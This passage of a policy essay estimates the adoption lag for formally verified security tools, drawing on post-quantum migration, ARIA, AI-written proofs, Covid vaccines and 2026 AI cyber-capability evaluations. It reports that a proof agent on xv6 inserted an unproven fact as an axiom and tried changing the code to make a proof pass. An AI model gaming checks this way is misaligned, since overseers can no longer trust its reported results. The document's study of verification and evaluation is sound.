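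Governments at first allowed about a decade for the move to post-quantum cryptography. NIST planned to discourage the old methods from 2030 and disallow them from 2035, according to Entrust's *How to Migrate Your Platform for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asked organisations to find where they use vulnerable encryption by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035, according to The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Timelines*. The EU's roadmap calls for national strategies, inventories and pilot projects to start by the end of 2026. The roadmap's targets are the end of 2030 for high-risk uses in critical infrastructure and 2035 for medium-risk ones, according to The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Security Deadlines are Here*.

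Organisations still have years of work to do after a standard is finished. The British timetable gives them until four years after NIST finished its standards just to find their old encryption. A large company may have it in purchased software, door locks, payment terminals and machines whose manufacturers no longer exist.

Several of the dates moved earlier in 2026. On 25 March, Google set a 2029 target for its move to post-quantum cryptography, as SiliconANGLE's *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026) reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, attributes the change to two new papers that marked a big advance in the technology. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for millions of websites, also chose 2029. Microsoft (2026) set the same goal for its products and services on 30 June, though it called the change "a multi-year engineering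 effort".

President Trump signed the executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026) on 22 June. It requires federal agencies to replace quantum-vulnerable key establishment in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031. According to the news report *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*, these deadlines are about five years earlier than before for many organisations.

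The order also sets intermediate deadlines. Every agency must name someone to lead the work by 22 July 2026, and the White House budget office must issue guidance on inventories by 20 September (DigiCert, 2026). NIST has until the end of 2027 to complete a pilot on federal systems, according to Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031*. If the pilot takes that long, agencies will have three years to apply its lessons to key establishment.

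A president was able to cut about five years from the schedule, which suggests that 2035 was never an estimate of how quickly agencies could do the work. Officials presumably set it partly by when they expected the threat. Agencies haven't met the new dates yet, so the dates aren't evidence of a shorter lag. They do show buyers hurrying in response to a visible danger, but only after the danger had moved closer.

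### Why browsers were faster than everything else

Web browsers account for most of the progress so far in adopting post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare turned on post-quantum key establishment by default in October 2022, before the standards were final, and browser updates then added support on the user's side, according to heise online's *Cloudflare Report*. Three years later, Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that most human traffic on its network used the new method. Including automated requests, the share rose from 32 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 57 percent a year later, according to Cloudflare data in TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*.

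Most of the people who made those requests took no action and didn't notice the change. The most common method is a hybrid that combines a new calculation with Curve25519, for which Firefox adopted verified code in 2017. An attacker has to break both, so adding the new calculation was fairly safe even while cryptographers were still examining it.

The 57 percent figure covers only key establishment, not signatures, and only Cloudflare's share of the web, which excludes the private link between a pumping station and its control room. It also leaves out the second connection behind an ordinary website, from Cloudflare to the site owner's server. Cloudflare could upgrade its end of visitors' connections for every customer at once, but it depends on each owner to upgrade their server. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* tracks the readiness of those servers separately.

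Adoption seems to be quick when the organisation that wants a change also decides what to install. This explanation fitted the verified programs, and it fits Google and Cloudflare well. Many website owners also got better protection without wanting it or even knowing about it, so a supplier that already controls the updates apparently doesn't need its customers to want the change.

The US government fits this pattern less well. The White House wants the change and can order its agencies to make it, yet it has given them four and a half years for keys and five and a half for signatures. Agencies still have to find their old encryption, and a twenty-year-old device may not accept a larger key. Fast adoption probably requires both a decision-maker who wants the change and a way to update the machines remotely. Browsers had both, federal agencies have the first, and many water companies may have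 neither.

### A range for the lag

| Case | Interval | Years | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum keys in browsers | Cloudflare's default to half of human traffic | 3 | Achieved |
| F-15EX fighter | Start on the fast track to full-rate production | Under 5 | Achieved |
| Google's and Microsoft's post-quantum migration | Standards to company targets | 5 | Planned |
| EU critical infrastructure, high-risk uses | Standards to target | 6 | Planned |
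| US federal high-value systems | Standards to deadlines | 6–7 | Planned |
| Britain's full post-quantum migration | Standards to target | 11 | Planned |
| Major US weapons | Programme start to first capability | 11 on average | Achieved |

A reasonable estimate for installing a certified product is about three years if one organisation can update the machines remotely, five to seven if large operators have to install it under pressure from higher authorities, and ten or more if they wait for old equipment to wear out. The middle estimate is the least certain because it is based mostly on plans, and the delays GAO has recorded suggest that some of those plans will run late.

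A verified firewall for waterworks probably belongs in the middle group if governments order companies to install it, and in the slowest group if they don't. If certification takes another two to four years, which is a guess, the total adoption lag with such an order is seven to eleven years. If that lag starts when ARIA's programme ends, as planned, in 2027, most waterworks would have the firewall between the end of 2034 and the end of 2038. That assumes the toolkit is ready for outside companies on the day the programme ends, which would be unusual.

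Verified AI controllers may take longer to adopt than new encryption because each site needs its own world model. But owners should need less persuading, since a controller can save them money from the first day, while an encryption upgrade has no visible benefit until somebody attacks. A controller for a national grid also needs only one buyer. NESO could plausibly have one in regular use three to five years after approval, whereas a hundred islands, each with its own model and budget cycle, could easily take ten years.

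## Whether the lag can be shortened

The estimate of seven to eleven years for a verified firewall is based on how long people took in the past, when they wrote nearly all the proofs by hand and most buyers had no reason to hurry. The main objection to the argument from adoption lag is that the next ten years need not resemble the last twenty. AI can write proofs, researchers can pick fields that adopt quickly, governments can speed up approval or order installation, and regulators and buyers can start work before the tools are ready.

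### Proofs written by AI

A proof assistant is a program in which people write proofs step by step while a small kernel checks that each step is valid. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested whether a general coding agent could write the proofs instead. They used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Proving a single lemma in Iris can take an expert days.

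The agent, Claude Code with the Opus 4.7 model, worked on one lemma at a time, with up to thirty attempts at each. After each failure it received the error message and the part still to be proved. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's core modules and another 217 about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier AI systems for Coq had proved between 12 and 48 percent of the theorems they attempted, on what Kan and colleagues consider easier material. But people had already written all the definitions and the statements to prove. The human-written proofs have also been public for years, so the model may have seen some in training.

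Agents do worse when they also have to write the program. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave them 43 software projects with 2,705 fixed specifications and asked them to write code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent. On the hard projects, the agents worked on each specification separately instead of building reusable lemmas.

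How well AI writes proofs depends heavily on the model. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which uses proofs from real Rust systems, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 57 percent of the 460 tasks whose original proofs used helper lemmas, and the larger Opus 4.5 succeeded on 87 percent. Small models are also becoming useful. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a model small enough to run on a company's own computers proved about 52 percent of a set of theorems from seL4. Such a model could suit a firm that can't send its code to an outside AI company.

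The most impressive result so far comes from *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), which verifies all of xv6, a Unix-like teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The theorem implies, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the screen can show only "hello world" or one of several listed errors. The proof covers several processors running at once and power failures at any moment. It applies to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

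The work took two people 102 days, or at most seven person-months, compared with 25 person-years for seL4. It cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented servers, and the agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of definitions and proofs. The comparison with seL4 is rough, because the two theorems differ and xv6 was not designed for critical uses such as flying a helicopter. The two researchers are also experienced specialists, and they typed 6,058 mostly short instructions to the agents. They found that agents prove things well but are poor at inventing the abstractions that make a large proof manageable.

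The effort needed to repeat a proof may matter more for adoption than the effort needed for the first one. Any change to the xv6 source code alters the machine code and breaks many proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich measured 25 such updates. The median one took an agent 35 minutes and two human instructions, and the slowest took about 12 hours. If agents can extend proofs to new chips and new versions with this little effort, buyers would no longer have to choose between the guarantee and the hardware they prefer, as early users of seL4 often did.

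Agents have also reduced the work needed to produce security software. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and verify encryption software and the programs that set up secure connections. For one encryption scheme, supervising the agents took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Allowing for review and preparation, Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving, but calls the single comparison illustrative. For most modules, the agents proved only that the program can't crash in certain ways, not that it computes the right result.

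If proof work makes up a share p of the lag L, and AI makes that work k times faster, the lag falls to L(1 − p + p/k). Suppose engineers spend one year of a ten-year lag adapting and re-proving the software. If AI makes that work 20 times faster, the lag falls to 9.05 years. Even if the work took no time at all, the lag would still be nine years.

AI-written proofs help more before the lag begins, because they can bring the readiness date forward by years. Each year gained this way adds as much slack as a year cut from installation. The proofs also make it affordable to verify products that nobody would have paid experts to verify by hand.

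### Checking what the proof is about

One of Philipp's agents made a mistake in its implementation of SSH, a protocol for logging in to a remote computer. Both computers derive their encryption keys by combining four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Every proof still passed, because nobody had specified the order as a property to prove. The connection seemed to work, but the first encrypted message failed when the program communicated with a standard SSH program.

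People who write proofs by hand tend to notice such omissions, as the seL4 researchers did, because they have to think through every case. An agent may instead work around what it can't prove. One of the xv6 agents couldn't prove a property of the file system because a bug made the property false. It tried changing the system's code, and on another attempt it added the missing fact as an axiom. The researchers caught the axiom because an automatic report listed everything the theorem assumed.

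People therefore have to check the specification itself, and they have little to check it against. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is right. In his example, a program lists the elements two lists have in common. Its specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification strong, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

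A specification for the island could have the same loophole. If it requires the frequency to stay near 50 hertz for every connected customer, the controller can comply by disconnecting everyone.

Software can find some of these holes. One method changes a correct answer into a wrong one and checks whether the specification still accepts it. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct answer is 2, 3. If the specification also accepts an empty list, it is too weak. Another method, which Lahiri and others developed, generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent with this method.

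AI can also draft specifications. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system that does so in about 28 minutes, at a cost of about 62 cents per program. People took five months to write the specification and proof for one program that reads security certificates. But a draft based on an existing program may describe what the program does, including its faults, instead of what the buyer needs it to do.

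To understand what the theorem about xv6 means, a reader must read 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines that describe the processor. That is a tiny fraction of the full proof, and the processor description can be reused for other software on the same kind of chip. If an assessor can carefully review 100 lines a day, which is a guess, the 4,627 lines take about nine weeks. Producing proofs faster doesn't shorten that review, and if AI makes verified products more common, the assessor's queue gets longer.

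AI makes documentation easier to write but doesn't give people more time to read it, so even those who commission a proof can overlook what it assumes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem about surviving power failures was empty, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this in a design note, but the note was long and they hadn't read all of it. They found out only when they asked an agent to file away the finished projects.

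The model of the machine needed correcting too. The researchers ran 77 tests on a software emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, and found 35 discrepancies with their model. For instance, the model's disk handled requests in order, but the emulated disk could reorder them. Engineers can run such tests on a computer in hours, but they have to wait for winter to compare a grid model with the grid in cold weather.

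Assessors also have to trust the checking software. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes an attempt to verify the checkers, which found faults in three proof checkers and five of the automatic solvers that verifiers rely on. Philipp has people review each specification and then stops the agents from editing it, so that they can't quietly weaken the requirement. He concedes that the reviewed specification may still be wrong when it is frozen.

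### ARIA's move to software

Researchers can also avoid part of the lag by working on products that spread quickly. ARIA's programme moved partly in this direction in November 2025, when it cancelled the selection of a team to develop machine learning that could use its tools. Applications were about to close. Dalrymple told ARIA that he would probably have chosen nobody, because he now expected ordinary AI companies to produce most of the abilities he needed. When he mentioned this to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, the technology officer asked why they shouldn't stop at once.

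ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning, about 30 percent of the programme's budget, to the toolkit. It also widened the toolkit's scope from controlling physical systems to software, hardware and other areas. Dalrymple wanted to start with information technology because time seemed short and feedback there is "much faster". He also wanted tools that would let people oversee AI systems doing long research projects.

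Ammann took over the programme in spring 2026, after Dalrymple had led it for almost three years. In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann puts cybersecurity first and leaves power grids, transport and medical devices until the tools have matured. The programme still runs until the end of 2027.

Dalrymple's reason holds for research. Professional hackers can test a firewall in six weeks, and engineers can have a new version ready soon afterwards. But fast feedback for researchers doesn't mean customers will adopt the product quickly. Although a verified firewall for waterworks is information technology, somebody still has to install it at 300 pumping stations.

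To shorten the adoption lag as well, the programme would need products that one organisation can install remotely. Ammann's list of possible applications includes some, such as cryptographic libraries and internet protocols. A browser maker or cloud company could deliver these in an ordinary update, as Mozilla did with its verified encryption code. They would protect connections between machines at many companies that know nothing about formal verification, but would not protect the old pump controllers at the end of those connections.

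The move has drawbacks. A firewall's specification is about messages, so a grid regulator would learn very little from its success about whether anyone can model the wind and the customers well enough. Physical pilots also need time. Ammann is considering another call for applications in 2027, but a team funded in the middle of that year would have six months before the programme ended. Finally, the certified controllers were originally meant to give companies a reason to wait for safer AI, and hardened software doesn't do that.

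Whether this was a good trade depends on the deadline. Suppose grid controllers would have been ready in 2028 and adopted ten years later, in 2038. If the deadline is 2033, they would have been five years late anyway, so ARIA has given up little protection by postponing them. If the deadline is 2040, they would have been two years early, and a three-year postponement makes them a year late. The change therefore makes most sense for someone who thinks the danger is close, as Dalrymple does.

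ARIA's own timetable is short compared with these lags. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), its programme directors usually serve three years, with a possible extension of two, because a fixed term makes them decisive. Fixed terms may well produce better research, but a director who finishes a tool at the end of their term will have left the role before the tool is adopted.

### Emergency approval and the Covid-19 vaccines

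Governments can approve products much faster when they are frightened enough. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. BioNTech and Pfizer gave their vaccine to the first volunteers in April and started the decisive trial on 27 July. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December and gave the first dose outside a trial six days later. The whole process took less than 11 months, compared with about four years for the previous record holder, the mumps vaccine, in the 1960s.

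Most of the time savings came from doing steps in parallel. Companies usually finish one phase of trials, study the results and raise money before they begin the next. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the last two phases into one trial with more than 43,000 participants, and Pfizer built up production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. In July, the American government promised to buy 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. European regulators began reading the data in October as it arrived, instead of waiting for a complete application.

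Regulators still required a large randomised trial of the vaccine. It recorded 170 cases of Covid-19, 162 of them among people who had received the placebo. But regulators shortened the follow-up. The FDA accepted a median of two months after the second dose for emergency use, so nobody could know in December 2020 how long the protection would last. It gave full approval only in August 2021.

Much of the work also predated the pandemic. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published their method for making RNA tolerable to the body. By 2017, researchers working on MERS, a related disease, had shown how to stabilise the protein that the vaccine imitates. Congress gave the FDA its modern power to authorise products in an emergency in 2004, and a 2005 law allowed the government to shield manufacturers from most lawsuits. The 11 months were therefore the last part of at least 15 years of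 preparation.

A firewall could be tested faster than a vaccine, because a government can hire hackers to attack it on the first day, while the vaccine trial had to wait until enough volunteers caught the disease. Certified AI controllers wouldn't gain the same speed, because a trial of a few months can't confirm that a blackout happens less than once in a thousand years.

Installation would be harder to speed up. Britain had given half its adults a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine by 20 March 2021, little more than three months after it started. But it was using only two vaccines by then, both injected in the upper arm, whereas a water company may find different equipment at every pumping station. Even for a task as simple as vaccination, coverage depended on money and organisation. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

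Rushed deployment can also do damage. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. An emergency programme that installed an insufficiently tested firewall in every waterworks could disrupt the water supply more than the attacks it was meant to prevent.

Unlike emergency approval, a mandate makes reluctant buyers act. But the American order on post-quantum encryption gave agencies more than four years to replace their keys, even though the technology's standards were already finished.

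Both measures usually follow a visible emergency, so their usefulness depends on how much harm can still be prevented afterwards. The vaccines came after the virus had killed more than a million people, but they were still well worth having because the pandemic continued. Firewalls approved after a smaller disaster caused by an AI system could likewise help prevent a larger one, but emergency approval would come too late if the first disaster were irreversible.

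### Starting before the readiness date

A cheaper approach, suggested by the vaccine laws, is to prepare for approval and installation while the researchers are still working. The ARIA programme funds some of this preparation, including work on how regulators can come to rely on suppliers' proofs. Ammann also wants somebody to maintain the toolkit, its documentation and its standards after 2027, but hasn't yet decided how this will be done.

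Some of the work doesn't depend on the finished product. A water company can find out now which controllers it has and what message formats they use. Regulators can practise on existing proofs, and xv6 would make a good exercise because trainees could try to find the false assumption about the disk in the earlier version. A regulator could also include a sum for verified defences in the next price control, to be released only if a product passes certification. This would reduce the risk of charging customers for something that never arrives.

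Trials can start early if a failure does no harm. Cloudflare was able to switch on post-quantum encryption before the standards were final because it kept the old method running as well. Similarly, the island's grid company could have an unfinished gatekeeper monitor the existing controller for a year and record which actions it would have blocked, without being able to block any. Engineers would learn where the world model was wrong, and the regulator would have a year of evidence before the certified version existed.

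Early preparation can go wrong if the tools change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that revising existing specifications was the slowest part of their project, because each change affected many dependent proofs. Many more people depend on a national standard. If a committee fixes the details of a gatekeeper in 2027 and researchers find a better design in 2029, suppliers may have to build the worse one or wait for the committee to start again. The early work should therefore focus on what any design will need, such as equipment inventories, trained assessors, money and liability rules.

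### How many years each measure saves

The table compares these measures using the water company's adoption lag, and all its figures are guesses. The first column of figures uses the earlier illustration, with three years for certification. In the second, AI does nearly all the proofs, documents and tests. In the third, the government has also prepared the standard, trained the assessors, reserved the money and paid for twice as many installation crews.

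| Step | Years at present | With AI | With AI, preparation and a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Waiting for the budget | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Tender | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pilot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Installation at 300 stations | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total | 10.5 | 8.5 | 4 |

If the firewall is ready at the start of 2028, the company finishes in mid-2038. AI brings that forward two years, to mid-2036, and the government another four and a half, to the start of 2032. Running the pilot during certification, as the vaccine makers overlapped their trials, could save one more year.

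AI shortens the steps that consist of thinking and writing. It can prove that a new version still meets the specification, assemble the evidence an assessor asks for and generate thousands of tests. It could also work out in advance how installers should connect each old controller. But a crew still has to go into a pumping station to do the work, and robots that could replace the crew would themselves have to be built, certified and bought.

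Liability is slow for a different reason: someone with enough money has to agree to bear the loss. AI can draft the contract, but it can't supply that agreement. If a certified controller blacks out the island, the grid company, the supplier, the people who wrote the world model and the assessor will each have reasons to blame another. Insurers prefer to set prices from a record of past accidents, which a new controller doesn't have. Governments took over much of this kind of risk by law in the pandemic, and they could do the same for verified defences.

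Trust also takes time to build, and more computing power can't shorten that time. MTU kept its old compiler partly because it had worked reliably for many years, and a supplier can't build such a record any faster. A proof is meant to substitute for the record, but it will do so only once assessors and buyers have seen enough proved systems work reliably in use. The first few products will therefore probably wait longest for acceptance, however quickly AI writes their proofs.

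## Dangerous capabilities as the deadline

If a firewall reaches the last pumping station in 2032 or 2038, whether that is too late depends on what people need it for. One possible deadline is the day an AI system becomes able to do a particular severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. A system that can shut down a waterworks endangers the people who drink the water, even if it isn't good at anything else.

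This candidate deadline has a practical advantage because developers already test for dangerous capabilities. They decide what safeguards a model needs using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which severe harm becomes possible.

### How developers set the thresholds

OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The framework covers areas including cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI that improves itself, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the lower cybersecurity threshold, called High, if it can build working remote attacks on well-defended systems using zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about yet. It also reaches High if it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into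 companies or industrial plants.

The higher threshold is called Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention.
- Given only a general goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

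Nobody can measure "many" or "hardened" exactly, so somebody has to judge whether a model qualifies. Developers sometimes treat a threshold as reached simply because their tests can't rule it out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September it said it believed Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

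The evidence for the second announcement was fairly strong. Astra got a perfect score on a test that asks models to write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the test material in training, so its staff collected 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. When experts tried it on a hardened browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer once the browser opened a file. On a hardened operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to take full control.

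One browser and one operating system are not quite "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes no test on industrial equipment. The company was also judging its own model. But it had some reason not to exaggerate the model's abilities, because the designation required it to add safeguards, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to add them.

The thresholds gave outsiders very little warning. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, about seven months before it declared Astra Critical. A water company that started looking for a verified firewall on the day of the first High model would probably still have been writing the tender when Astra arrived.

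### The simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, provides a more independent measure. It builds cyber ranges, which are imitation networks for a model to attack on its own. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. A full attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete them.

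AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete solution, in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

A few weeks later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed that test, but it got stuck among the ordinary computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

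Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Both networks were also easy targets, because nobody was defending them and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published results for the hardest in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Its protections include automatic security software on the computers, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike the earlier range, it has no deliberately planted route for the attacker to find.

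Each model started with a network connection but no login and had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it could finish. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newest model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

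AISI had disabled the models' safeguards for the test. The network had no human defenders, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A wrongly configured router also let the models make their connections appear internal, so they started further into the network than AISI had intended.

Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

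Proving that the router's software obeys its configuration would not have prevented the fault, because the configuration itself was wrong. Engineers would have needed to prove a property of the whole network, that nobody outside it can pose as an insider.

Even with these definitions, the deadline in cybersecurity is therefore spread over several dates. AI could take over a weakly defended network by April 2026, complete a simulated industrial attack soon afterwards, and defeat a hardened network by the end of the year. The models involved were all still under their developers' control. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

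A strict planner would set D at 2026 and a more lenient one at 2027. If guaranteed-safe tools are ready in 2028 and the lag is seven years, the slack is −9 or −8 years. Even if every water company could install the firewall overnight, it would be a year or two late, so with either deadline, adoption lag adds to the delay but isn't the reason the tools miss it.

### The backlog of known flaws

Defenders have also used these models to look for flaws before attackers find them. Their record since April 2026 measures adoption lag under a live threat. The product being adopted is about as simple as possible, a patch for software that people already use.

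Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in Project Glasswing, a scheme to secure important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Anthropic itself scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had told their maintainers, who are often volunteers, about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had fixed 75 of them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

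Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. If that average covers only flaws somebody had already fixed, it leaves out the slowest ones. Later counts suggest that these are the great majority:

| Count | Flaws | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers, May 2026 | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All Anthropic's open-source findings, September | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
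| Verified flaws from Anthropic and its partners, October | about 134,500 | over 9,300 | 7% |
| All Anthropic's open-source findings, early November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| Open-source flaws in 680 projects, late November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and the early November figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws. In those two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its list and recorded 15 more fixes.

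The very low percentages are somewhat unfair to the maintainers. Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the 37,966 findings public by November, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Some findings are also wrong or trivial. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives the October total. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds the number of fixes and reports that only 33 organisations supplied data. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. Even if every fix had gone to a different serious flaw, only 28 percent of the serious flaws would have been fixed, so at least seven in ten were probably still open.

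The late-November count in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) probably measures something different from the count three weeks earlier, because maintainers are unlikely to have gone from 15 fixes in two months to 400 in three weeks. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that something about the data looked fishy and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Still, every count shows at most about one flaw in seven fixed.

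Organisations that fix their own code have done far better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Companies using another Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the companies' control over their own code. Browsers adopted verified encryption quickly for the same reason.

All these figures cover only the release of a patch, not its installation. The totals don't separate industrial equipment from other software, but industrial equipment is probably among the slowest to be patched. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* quotes a security executive saying that older operational systems may be difficult to patch or unable to support modern protections.

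Maintainers will soon have less time to fix serious flaws before Anthropic publishes them. The deadline will drop from 90 days to 30 for reports from January 2027. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), Anthropic is making this change because other people's models increasingly find the same flaws. Once a fix exists, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before it releases the full technical details.

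Suppose a water company can update its pump controllers only during maintenance, once every 182 days, and a fix is equally likely to come out at any point in that cycle. If the details of the flaw are published 30 days after the fix, they are public before the company has installed it in about 84 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent if the delay is 45 days. With the 30-day delay, attackers can read the details for an average of about 63 days before the company installs the fix, counting all cases. Anthropic expects critical infrastructure to need longer and will agree a timetable with the supplier, but this delays only Anthropic's own publication. An attacker could still use a model to find the flaw independently.

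Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours and to take offline any old systems they can't scan, patch or monitor. For a pumping station, disconnection may be the best measure available this year. It costs much less than a new firewall, although the company may have to send staff to stations it used to run remotely.

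The backlog is discouraging for guaranteed-safe tools in one way. A correction is small and usually free, and it needs no tender. If maintainers and operators can't keep up with corrections, they will find it even harder to install a verified replacement.

Verification would be worth the trouble because fixes protect only against flaws somebody has found, and each new model finds more. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, which AISI doesn't predict, the tasks would become about 34 times as long during a two-year certification. A proof that a firewall has no memory errors would still hold against attackers at the end of that period, provided its assumptions held.

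But much of the danger lies outside those assumptions. A firewall with no bugs will still let in someone who has stolen an engineer's password. Among large organisations in the NCSC's annual report, 88 percent of incidents began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

### Biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 if it can help make new ones that could do far more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2, although without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

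The evidence that AI helps beginners is weaker for laboratory work than for cybersecurity. A randomised trial with 153 novices found that AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on their success in the laboratory. The trial could have missed a real effect, though. If the two groups were about equal in size and half of the unaided group succeeded at a task, the trial would have had a good chance of detecting an improvement only if it was about 23 percentage points or more. Newer models may also help more.

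AISI finds that AI now answers biology questions far better than people with doctorates, who scored 38 percent on its test, but that knowledge alone falls far short of the support a trained researcher gives in a laboratory. A model can try a network attack thousands of times because the attack takes place entirely on computers, whereas someone making a virus has to grow it, and each failure takes days and uses up materials.

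So there may still be time before a biological deadline, at least for CB-2. But formally verified tools are of little use against biological risks. Nobody can write a checkable specification that stops a model from ever giving dangerous biological help in a conversation, because the same fact may help both a vaccine developer and an attacker.

The best opportunity is in screening DNA orders. Synthesisers that provably refuse orders for listed pathogens could help against CB-1, as long as nobody can evade the check, for instance by ordering harmless-looking pieces and joining them later. They would help much less against the new weapons covered by CB-2.

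Coverage would also have to be nearly complete. If 19 of 20 suppliers use verified machines, an attacker can go to the twentieth. Older machines would remain in laboratories for years, and a law that applied only to new ones wouldn't remove them. Laboratories and governments can achieve more with ordinary measures, such as checking customers and detecting outbreaks early, most of which don't need a proof.

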